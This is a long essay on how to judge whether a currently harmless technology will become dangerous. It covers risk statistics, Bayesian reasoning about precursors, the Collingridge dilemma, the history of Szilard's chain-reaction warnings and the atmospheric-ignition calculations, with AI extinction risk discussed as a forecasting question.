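# How to judge whether a technology that is harmless now will be dangerous later

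## What present harmlessness can and cannot show

Some technologies are harmless at first but do great damage later, when they are used at a larger scale or after a further discovery. Others are expected to become dangerous but never do. Telling the two apart is a problem in risk assessment, the field that estimates how likely and how severe harms are. Its standard methods need accidents to count or a system to test, and neither exists until the dangerous version of the technology does. The problem has arisen with nuclear fission, refrigerant gases, genetically engineered bacteria and, most recently, artificial intelligence.

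In a dispute over whether a technology will become dangerous, one side can often truthfully say that it has caused no harm so far, and the other can reply that no harm was expected yet. The experiment that would settle the dispute may require a machine that nobody can build, produce a result only after the damage is done, or risk causing the damage itself.

A clean record limits how high the risk is likely to be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons of a standard rule for calculating that limit. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the highest risk compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean results in a row when the risk is p, equal to 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A surgeon with 300 clean operations may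 therefore still face a risk of 1 in 100, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

The rule assumes that the next trial resembles the earlier ones. This is reasonable for the 301st operation of the same kind, but not for the first strong version of a device after 300 weak ones.

Even when the trials are alike, the number needed can be impractically large. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg worked out how many mice it would take to measure the genetic effect of about 150 millirems of radiation, close to the yearly dose that standard-setting bodies then accepted. If the effect is proportional to the dose, experiments at high doses imply that this dose raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Confirming that directly, at 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice.

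### Where a forecast comes from

If a technology's own record cannot settle whether it will become dangerous, a forecast needs another basis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement. They were criticising the use of numerical forecasts of human extinction from AI in government policy, but the same three categories apply to any technology.

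Forecasting from past cases requires a reference class, a set of past events that the forecaster considers similar enough to the event in question to estimate its probability. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, perhaps of the same age, but nothing dictates that choice. The philosopher Alan Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that one event fits several descriptions, and its probability can change with the description. This matters little for car insurance, but more for an event without precedent, because the candidate classes hardly resemble the event or one another. People estimating the chance of extinction from AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control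 of it.

Extrapolating from past data is unreliable when the event lies far outside their range, even if the data are plentiful. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took an analysis of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to the whole human population. This gave a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorist attack in the next fifty years, a number that titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The curve fits the data over three orders of magnitude, but the extrapolation covers another seven, so a very slight downward bend would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more. Extrapolation works better for asteroids, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size to estimate how often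 huge ones occur. But titotal notes that even these data only give the chance of an asteroid being on course for Earth, and don't show whether people would manage to deflect it.

A mechanism-based prediction instead starts from an account of how the harm would happen, so it doesn't need an earlier disaster, but the account may be incomplete. Engineers in Weinberg's day estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by drawing trees of component failures and combining the known reliability of each part. This gave figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted these figures because nobody could prove that the trees included every way a reactor could fail, and checking them directly would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. The theory behind a calculation can also be wrong, which matters a great deal in the disputes over atmospheric ignition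 and particle colliders.

Somebody also has to think of how the technology could cause harm. A regulator who worries that a new drug will harm the liver knows what liver damage is and mainly needs to find out how often it will occur. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI may cause some harms that nobody has imagined, and that an analyst cannot put a probability on an event nobody has thought of. The paper calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

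New technology does not always bring a new causal mechanism, however. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses pollution as an example. An unfamiliar industrial process still uses energy and releases materials, and scientists can predict where those go and what they do. According to the article, most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the past forty years involved familiar mechanisms like these. Regulators have had more trouble when the mechanism was newly identified, or when the harm depended on how people and governments responded to the invention.

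The remaining option is a subjective probability, a number that expresses a person's degree of belief, whether or not a model or a record of past cases supports it. These numbers vary widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The form of the question can affect the answer even more than the choice of people. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey reported by titotal, college graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked again, giving examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and requesting answers in the form "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 15 million.

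Lohn attributes part of the trouble to using one percentage to express both randomness and ignorance. He imagines that you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. If the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, the chance of rolling a star is 1 in 3. But you have firm evidence for only one star, which would make the chance 1 in 6, and the hidden faces could all have stars, which would make it 4 in 6. All three answers are reasonable, and a listener who hears only a number cannot tell whether the speaker meant an estimate, a minimum or a maximum.

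A good track record also doesn't show whom to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster score higher, an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common measure. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of extinction risk run too high because nobody can catch the exaggeration. This is a strong argument against treating a bare number as a finding. But a confident one-in-a-million estimate for an unprecedented event is no better supported than a confident 10%, and the lack of a trustworthy number is no reason to ignore a proposed mechanism for harm that other people can inspect.

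### What each side expects to see first

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say exactly when a clean record matters. Suppose someone gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that a technology turns dangerous past some threshold of power or scale, and 80% to the hypothesis that it stays safe. The technology is still below the threshold, and ten years go by without harm. The rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance that the hypothesis gave to what actually happened, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here both hypotheses made ten quiet years certain:

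(0.20 × 1) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.20

The answer is still 20%. It would be 20% after a hundred years too, so long as the technology stayed below the threshold.

We can add a precursor to the example, meaning a smaller or earlier effect that should appear before the predicted harm if the prediction is right. We assume the precursor has a 50% chance of having appeared by now if the danger hypothesis is true, and a 10% chance if the safety hypothesis is true, since the effect might have an innocent cause. If the precursor has not appeared, the probability of danger is (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90), or about 12%. If it has appeared, the probability is (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10), or about 56%.

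| Observation | Chance if dangerous | Chance if safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm below the threshold | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Precursor absent | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 12% |
| Precursor present | 50% | 10% | 5 | 56% |

The fourth column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence as how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, however impressive it may feel. Ten years of safety has a ratio of 1 unless the people who fear the technology have committed themselves to a date or level at which it becomes dangerous. If they had given even odds that the threshold lay below the level already reached, then reaching that level unharmed would lower the 20% probability to about 11%.

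Anyone who would treat the precursor's appearance as evidence of danger must also treat its absence as evidence of safety. The absence usually counts for less because it was the more likely outcome from the start. In the example, the precursor had an 82% chance of not appearing. The rule also doesn't explain how to arrive at the initial 20% chance of danger. If Lohn's two groups both accepted the chances in the table and the precursor then appeared, the concerned group would move from 25% to about 63% and the sceptics from 0.1% to about 0.5%. One precursor would not settle their disagreement, but they would agree on what had counted as evidence.

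It is more useful to ask each side what it expects to see before the harm than to ask how worried it is. Both sides need to record their answers beforehand, because almost anything can look like a warning sign once the harm has happened. Some dangers may have no early signs. In those cases, the absence of signs is as consistent with a correct warning as with a mistaken one, and the argument has to rest only on how the technology would cause harm.

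### Untestable now and untestable at all

Weinberg coined "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. His examples ranged from the experiment that would need eight billion mice to the behaviour of a single statesman in a crisis. In a reply also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, Harvey Brooks accepted the idea but complained that the examples mixed questions that the institutions of science can never answer with questions that they cannot answer yet because knowledge has not advanced far enough.

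A claim about a machine that engineers will finish in fifteen years is untestable today but may be easy to test then. A sceptic today can fairly say that the claim is unconfirmed, but not that it has no content. The claim that a "sufficiently advanced" machine will bring disaster is different if the person making it replies to every harmless machine that it was not advanced enough. No number of harmless machines could then count against the claim, so its likelihood ratio stays at 1. Critics have said that warnings about AI are untestable in this way, and whether they are right depends on what the people giving the warnings said they expected to see.

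The difficulty of checking a claim is not evidence that its opposite is true. If nobody can now test whether a future machine will be dangerous, nobody can now test whether it will be safe either. Weinberg observed that no finite experiment can prove that something in the environment is totally harmless.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting until the question becomes testable means acting when the technology is harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms have invested in the technology, other systems depend on it, and people who earn their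 living from it will defend it.

Collingridge's answer was to make decisions that people could correct cheaply if they proved mistaken, rather than to improve forecasting. He called the expense of applying a remedy the "control cost". In practice, this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and distrusting projects with long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations. He thought it better to avoid decisions that could not be taken in small steps. Genus and Stirling find him vague on who should have a say, because he wanted the people affected by a technology to have influence but did not explain how to identify them in advance.

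Efforts to control technology since 1980 have gone better than the starkest reading of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades, and pollution controls that lagged behind the growth of industry and then caught up. According to the article, catching up counts as success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. Collingridge's remedy of correcting mistakes has the same limit, since it works only when mistakes leave time for correction. Where a harm might arrive all at once, some people argue for acting before the evidence is in, and the precautionary principle is the best-known form of that argument.

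### False alarms and missed warnings

Acting early risks responding to a false alarm, and waiting risks a missed warning. A false alarm is a warning of serious harm from something that would not have caused it. A missed warning is a real danger that people dismissed or did not act on in time. It would help to know which error is more common, but that is hard to find out, as one serious attempt shows.

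In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies on early warnings, all of them warnings that had been missed. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the sequel. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation and concluded that four of them were: the American swine flu programme of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf blight, a disease of maize. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unsettled.

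Their figures are too weak to support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case as a false alarm only if governments had regulated the suspected risk and scientists had at least "high confidence" that it was absent. This excluded disputed cases. It also excluded the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator acted on it, even though the claim frightened many parents and is a false alarm in the ordinary sense. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles about overreaction, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings in general prove false, just as the first volume does not show that all warnings prove true.

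The same caution applies to the cases that follow, from the nuclear chain reaction to AI. In each, people had to argue about a serious harm before any decisive test was possible, and they left enough of their reasoning in writing for a later reader to check it against what they could have known. Some of the warnings proved right and some did not, while those about AI and mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) are still open. All of them are famous, and a warning becomes famous by coming true or by failing spectacularly. The set therefore leaves out warnings that came to nothing and were forgotten, as well as harms that nobody predicted, so the share of these warnings that came true is not a base rate for the next one.

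## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that people who expected useful power from splitting atoms were talking "moonshine". In December 1942 a team in Chicago under Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, and less than three years later the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs. People who warn about other technologies often tell this story because Rutherford was wrong and an outsider, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, was right. But Szilard was also wrong about many things, and Rutherford had sound reasons for most of what he said.

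### Rutherford's evidence

By 1933 physicists had known for three decades that atoms hold enormous energy, but they doubted that anyone could get out more than they put in. In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, had fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the proton had carried. But by a figure Rutherford used in 1936, only one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. Even if accelerating each proton took only 20,000 electronvolts, the experiment used more than 100,000 times the energy it released.

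*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of how people reacted to the discovery of fission, gives the fullest newspaper version of Rutherford's remark about atomic energy. In that version he spoke only of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The notes to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) contain two blunter versions. One, a summary in *Nature*, omits both conditions. The other, from a 1939 biography, has Rutherford saying that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

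The narrow claim was correct, but the broad one assumed that physicists had already found every kind of nuclear reaction that mattered. H. H. Sheldon of New York University said at the time that he could not believe the discovery of new principles was over, but most of the American scientists the Associated Press quoted sided with Rutherford. One of them was Isidor Rabi of Columbia University, who argued very differently six years later.

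### One neutron in, two neutrons out

Szilard had left Germany in 1933, soon after Hitler came to power, and had never worked in nuclear physics. In recollections taped around 1960, he describes reading about the speech in a newspaper and thinking it over as he walked through London. As he crossed Southampton Row, it occurred to him that some element might split when it absorbed one neutron and give off two. A large enough mass of that element could then sustain a chain reaction.

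The neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it as they repel protons. A reaction that produced its own neutrons would not need an accelerator to supply them, so Rutherford's calculation would no longer apply. But Szilard did not know whether there was any element that could sustain such a reaction.

A chain reaction is powerful because the number of neutrons can double with each round. If every neutron splits another nucleus, one neutron becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than 10²⁴ after eighty, which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would react completely in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

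In practice some neutrons escape through the surface, and some enter nuclei that absorb them without splitting. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another:

k = (neutrons released per split) × (fraction of them that cause another split)

Uranium releases about 2.5 neutrons per split, so at least 40% of them must cause another split for k to reach 1. Small differences in k around 1 have large effects. After a hundred rounds, 1,000 neutrons dwindle to about 6 if k is 0.95 and grow to about 130,000 if k is 1.05.

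The size of the lump matters because neutrons appear throughout the material but escape only at the surface. A ball with twice the radius has eight times the volume but only four times the surface area, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1. Szilard believed his 1934 patent application was the first document to develop the concept.

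Anyone who tested such an element by assembling larger and larger lumps would have a nearly perfect safety record until shortly before the disaster, but that record would be weak evidence that the next lump was safe. The number of neutrons released per split, however, is the same in a small sample as in a large one. Once physicists knew which element to test, in 1939, they could measure that number long before anybody had a critical mass.

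### Five years of wrong candidates

In 1933 Szilard went to Cambridge and proposed to Rutherford a chain reaction without neutrons, in which alpha particles (helium nuclei) would knock protons out of light elements and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford knew that each step rarely succeeded. "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," Szilard told Edward Teller. Badash and colleagues suggest that this rebuff may have turned his attention to neutrons, though that does not quite fit his own account of having the idea on a walk through London.

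Szilard's first candidate for a neutron reaction was beryllium. According to the published atomic masses, a beryllium nucleus was heavier than the pieces it could break into, so it should have been able to break apart and release energy. It did not do so by itself, and Szilard guessed that a neutron might set it off. But the physicist Hans Bethe later discovered that the published mass of helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. When Szilard asked for a large block of beryllium to test, the physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck in England "with such fantastic ideas", though he might in Russia.

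Szilard then wanted to test all 92 known elements in turn. He thought £2,000 would pay for the apparatus and an assistant. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, tried to raise the money but failed.

The historian Alex Wellerstein defends the physicists who were unreceptive to Szilard, whom he calls "half-crank and half-visionary". In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he told the researcher Katja Grace that there was no good reason in 1934 to think the idea would work. Szilard's patent depended on a nuclear reaction that nobody had seen. It also included several mistaken ideas, such as particles made of two or four neutrons, and no experiment supported any of it.

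This is a good reason for giving the idea a low probability but a weaker one for not testing it, since £2,000 was a small price for finding out whether such powerful bombs were possible. Still, a physicist in 1934 could not have known that this proposal deserved the money more than other strange ones, and nobody has counted how many of those would have led nowhere. Wellerstein also doubts that Szilard would have used the money well, because he was better at ideas than at experiments.

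The reaction Szilard needed was already taking place in other people's laboratories. From 1934 Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons, and uranium gave them a puzzling mixture of radioactive products. They thought they had probably made elements heavier than uranium. Chemists in Berlin and Paris spent the next four years trying to identify as many as sixteen of these products and attributed ten to new heavy elements, but the uranium atoms were breaking in two. The precursor of a dangerous technology can therefore be present for years without anyone recognising it, if nobody has thought of the mechanism behind it.

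It may have been fortunate that nobody discovered fission earlier. Physics Today's *On the belated discovery of fission* treats the timing of the discovery as one of the "great what-ifs of world history". According to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun his search in Britain, because Germany might then have built the bomb first.

### The secret patent

Szilard began filing patent applications in March 1934. He had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about cities destroyed by atomic bombs, and he did not want the chain reaction to become public. British law allowed a patent to stay secret only if the inventor assigned it to the government, so Szilard assigned the chain reaction patent to the Admiralty, with a warning about explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". It remained secret until 1949.

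Szilard may have had aims other than secrecy. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was mainly trying to interest the British authorities and get them to fund research, which they did not do.

In 1935 he also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another, as the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. He expected most people to think action premature until it was too late, which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. British physicists thought his chain reaction could not work, and they were right about the versions he was then proposing. They also suspected that he wanted the patents for money, and they disliked secrecy in science.

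By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up. He had suspected that indium could sustain a chain reaction, but his experiments in Rochester, New York, showed that its odd behaviour could be explained without its nuclei splitting. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. The decision was reasonable on the evidence he had, but nuclear fission, which would make a chain reaction possible, was discovered that same month.

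### Fission and Fermi's 10 per cent

That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a product of uranium they had taken for radium was barium, which is little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had stretched like a drop of liquid and broken in two, releasing about 200 million electronvolts. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" In forty years physicists had seen nuclei lose only small pieces, which Badash and colleagues think is why so few had considered anything larger.

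Szilard, who had moved to America, heard the news in January 1939. The two fragments were heavy for their electric charge, so he concluded that they must shed neutrons, and that this element might sustain the chain reaction he had imagined in 1933. He cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent in force. He also asked Rabi to tell Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia, that the matter should stay secret, but Fermi dismissed the message.

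Rabi took Szilard to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that uranium would emit neutrons and sustain a chain reaction, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said he would get excited if a doctor gave him a 10 per cent chance of dying of pneumonia.

The source for this exchange is Szilard, speaking some twenty years later. Fermi's 10 per cent was a subjective probability, given before anyone had counted the neutrons. That the reaction turned out to be possible does not show that his estimate was bad, since things with a 10 per cent chance do happen. Rabi objected to treating a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe as if it were nothing, without disputing the number itself.

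Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that required. Fermi wanted to play down an unproven possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would come true and take precautions. Their disagreement was about how to act while the facts were uncertain, so agreeing on the probability would not have resolved it.

### Counting the neutrons

Unlike most disputes of this kind, theirs could move forward with an afternoon's experiment. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent over from England. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons, an effect he had helped discover in 1934 while pursuing his mistaken first candidate for a chain reaction. Any neutrons from splitting uranium would be fast, so he could use a detector to distinguish them from the source's slow ones. On 3 March 1939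 he and Walter Zinn placed uranium beside the block and detected fast neutrons.

Fermi's team also found the neutrons, using a different apparatus, as did Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission and the French about 3.5. The true figure is 2.5.

Uranium might have given off no neutrons when it split, and Szilard's idea would then have failed again, as it had with beryllium and indium. Physicists did not have to share his fears to see that checking for neutrons was the right test. The day after his group at Columbia confirmed fission, John Dunning wrote in his notebook that neutrons, if emitted, might make the reaction self-perpetuating.

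A chain reaction required each split atom to release more than one neutron, but even then other materials might absorb too many of them. In the spring of 1939 Szilard and Fermi placed uranium in water, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. They found that the uranium gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, and they were inclined to think the mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that the water absorbed too many neutrons and that using less of it would make the uranium absorb more. Szilard then turned to graphite, a form of carbon, to slow the neutrons. Fermi's team built dozens of experimental stacks of graphite and uranium before one of them sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

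### What physicists expected in 1939

Newspapers discussed atomic bombs throughout 1939, and Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person could have known that such weapons were conceivable. But most nuclear physicists thought they were far off, probably a job for the next generation, and Fermi left New York that summer to study cosmic rays. In Britain, George Thomson thought there was an even chance of making a power source but that a bomb was far less likely. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe that anyone could make a bomb.

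Some of the doubters argued from what had not happened in nature. As early as 1922, Rutherford told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration because, if it were feasible, it "should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In 1939, Frisch concluded that fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction, because uranium ore still lay in the ground. But undisturbed ore was a poor guide to how purified uranium would behave when physicists carefully arranged it in graphite.

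Bohr's doubts were better founded. In February 1939 he suggested that slow neutrons were splitting only uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could separate enough of it, because this would take "the entire efforts of a country". Later that month he said publicly that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy everything for miles around. He was nearly right about the size of the effort, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make it. The United States spent two billion dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb.

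The expected size of the bomb was another reason for doubt. In 1939 people pictured a bomb containing tons of ordinary uranium, and Weart notes that the sceptics were entirely correct about that design. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough. The sceptics' mistake was to assume that their argument against one design ruled out all the others.

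### Joliot publishes

Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939 to suggest that physicists might have to withhold results on neutrons, and promised a cable if his colleagues agreed on a plan. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French published the discovery that fission releases neutrons, but not yet how many it releases.

Fermi disliked secrecy but had agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia papers were waiting at the *Physical Review*. At the end of March Szilard and his friends sent a formal proposal to Paris. Journals would record the date they received each paper, to protect the author's priority, but would withhold publication. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Blackett and Cockcroft supported the plan in Britain, and Bohr reluctantly agreed.

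Joliot refused. Weart lists several reasons: he believed in open science, he doubted everyone would keep to the agreement, and he feared rivals who published first would win the money for nuclear power. He also thought German and Soviet physicists already understood what fission might do. The French wrongly believed the secret was already out, because an American news release had described some neutrons that emerge seconds after fission as if they were the important ones. At Columbia, George Pegram, the head of the physics department, decided to publish partly because Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who knew the results, though Szilard himself had told that physicist in confidence.

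The French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. Within days Thomson alerted the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. The estimate was too high, so it made a chain reaction look easier to achieve than it was.

Later efforts at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but Pegram persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

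### What Szilard achieved

Grace wrote a 72-page report on Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether he had predicted nuclear weapons years in advance and reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* lists her main conclusions, with the caution that nobody has separately vetted them. She credits him with several correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But his patent did not keep the technology secret or interest the military. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, although this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

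His best-known action was drafting the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Grace found that the letter led to a government committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Wellerstein told Grace that the decisive push came in 1941, when British scientists convinced the science administrator Vannevar Bush that the United States could build a bomb. He thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter. Physics World, however, repeats the common view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project.

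Szilard was right about the physics, but he had less influence than he does in the popular story. He correctly thought that Germany might try to build a bomb, but his fear that it was close to having one was mistaken.

### Using the case as an analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, are among the best-known people who now compare their warnings to the nuclear case. That case refutes the common argument that a technology must be safe if it has done no harm and experts dismiss its potential. In January 1939 uranium had never exploded and eminent physicists had long dismissed the idea of atomic power, but anyone who concluded that uranium was therefore safe would have been wrong.

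But Szilard's case doesn't tell us how often dismissed warnings come true, because people remember him for being right. At least two of his candidate elements had failed before 1939, and other scientists found the one that worked. Some of the predictions that Badash and colleagues collected show that the record of his whole field is just as mixed.

| Year | Who | Expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
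| 1900 | Henry Bolton, chemist | Radium might light bicycle lamps | It did not |
| 1903 | Frederick Soddy, chemist | The earth might be a store of explosives awaiting a detonator | It was not |
| 1924 | J. B. S. Haldane, biochemist | Atomic energy would come, but after travel to the moon | It came well before |
| 1930 | Robert Millikan, physicist | Humans could not do "titanic physical damage" | Atomic bombs in 1945 |
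| 1935 | Frédéric Joliot, physicist | Scientists would produce explosive chain reactions | They did |
| 1936 | Niels Bohr, physicist | Practical nuclear energy was growing more remote | A reactor in 1942 |

One could cite Joliot as a reason to believe warnings or Soddy as a reason to doubt them, but neither example shows how likely another technology is to become dangerous.

Rutherford was less dismissive of nuclear energy than his "moonshine" remark suggests, because people remember the word without the conditions he attached to it. Around 1930 he suggested to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of Britain's defence committee, that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. In January 1936 he said publicly that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Fission later provided that way. The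 evidence in 1933 justified him in saying that no known process would work, but not that none ever would.

The comparison also depends on the date. By March 1939 physicists knew which element to test and which number to measure, and the first test took an afternoon. Rival laboratories got compatible answers within weeks, and a well-understood theory connected the number to the danger. None of this was true in 1933, when Szilard had only a conditional idea and knew of no element it applied to. In most disputes over a future technology, including the one over AI, the two sides have not agreed on any measurement comparable to the neutron count. These disputes are closer to the situation in 1933, when the warning was harder to check and doubt was more reasonable.

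Szilard also had less to prove than people who warn of accidents. He only had to show that an enormous explosion was possible, because he could expect governments at war to want one. Someone who predicts that a technology will cause a disaster its makers don't want must also explain why they would fail to prevent it, and the neutron count is not evidence about that.

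## Atmospheric ignition, particle colliders and the reliability of calculated risks

In 1939 physicists could find out whether uranium might sustain a chain reaction by counting the neutrons from a small sample. Three years later some of them asked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, which they could test completely only by exploding one. A similar problem arose in 1999, when people feared that a new particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth. In both cases physicists used known laws and observations of nature to calculate how large the danger could be, and concluded that it was negligible. But some of the safety arguments contained mistakes, and we can't trust a calculated risk of one in a billion more than we trust the reasoning behind it.

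### Teller's worry about the air

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, was interested in a hydrogen bomb, which would use the heat of a fission bomb to fuse nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and release even more energy. He asked whether the same heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world.

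Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, about the danger. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe calculated that it was "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse, because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. In a 1991 interview, which the science writer John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced and that he never thought of the danger when he watched the first test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are more guarded, pointing out that physicists could not rule out ignition on experimental grounds because nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

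### Energy in and energy out

The most detailed calculation now public dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote it as a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943 but never published it.

They reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. They therefore calculated both rates at different temperatures and took the ratio:

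safety factor = (energy radiated away per second) / (energy produced by fusion per second)

If the ratio is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out.

They had no measurements of the energy produced and chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they touched and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and helium. Many fusions would release less.

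How much energy the air loses depends on its electrons. Air this hot is a mixture of bare nuclei and loose electrons, and the nuclei gradually pass energy to the electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays, which physicists call bremsstrahlung, or "braking radiation". Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away.

At lower temperatures the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains, because few nuclei moved fast enough to overcome their repulsion. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees).

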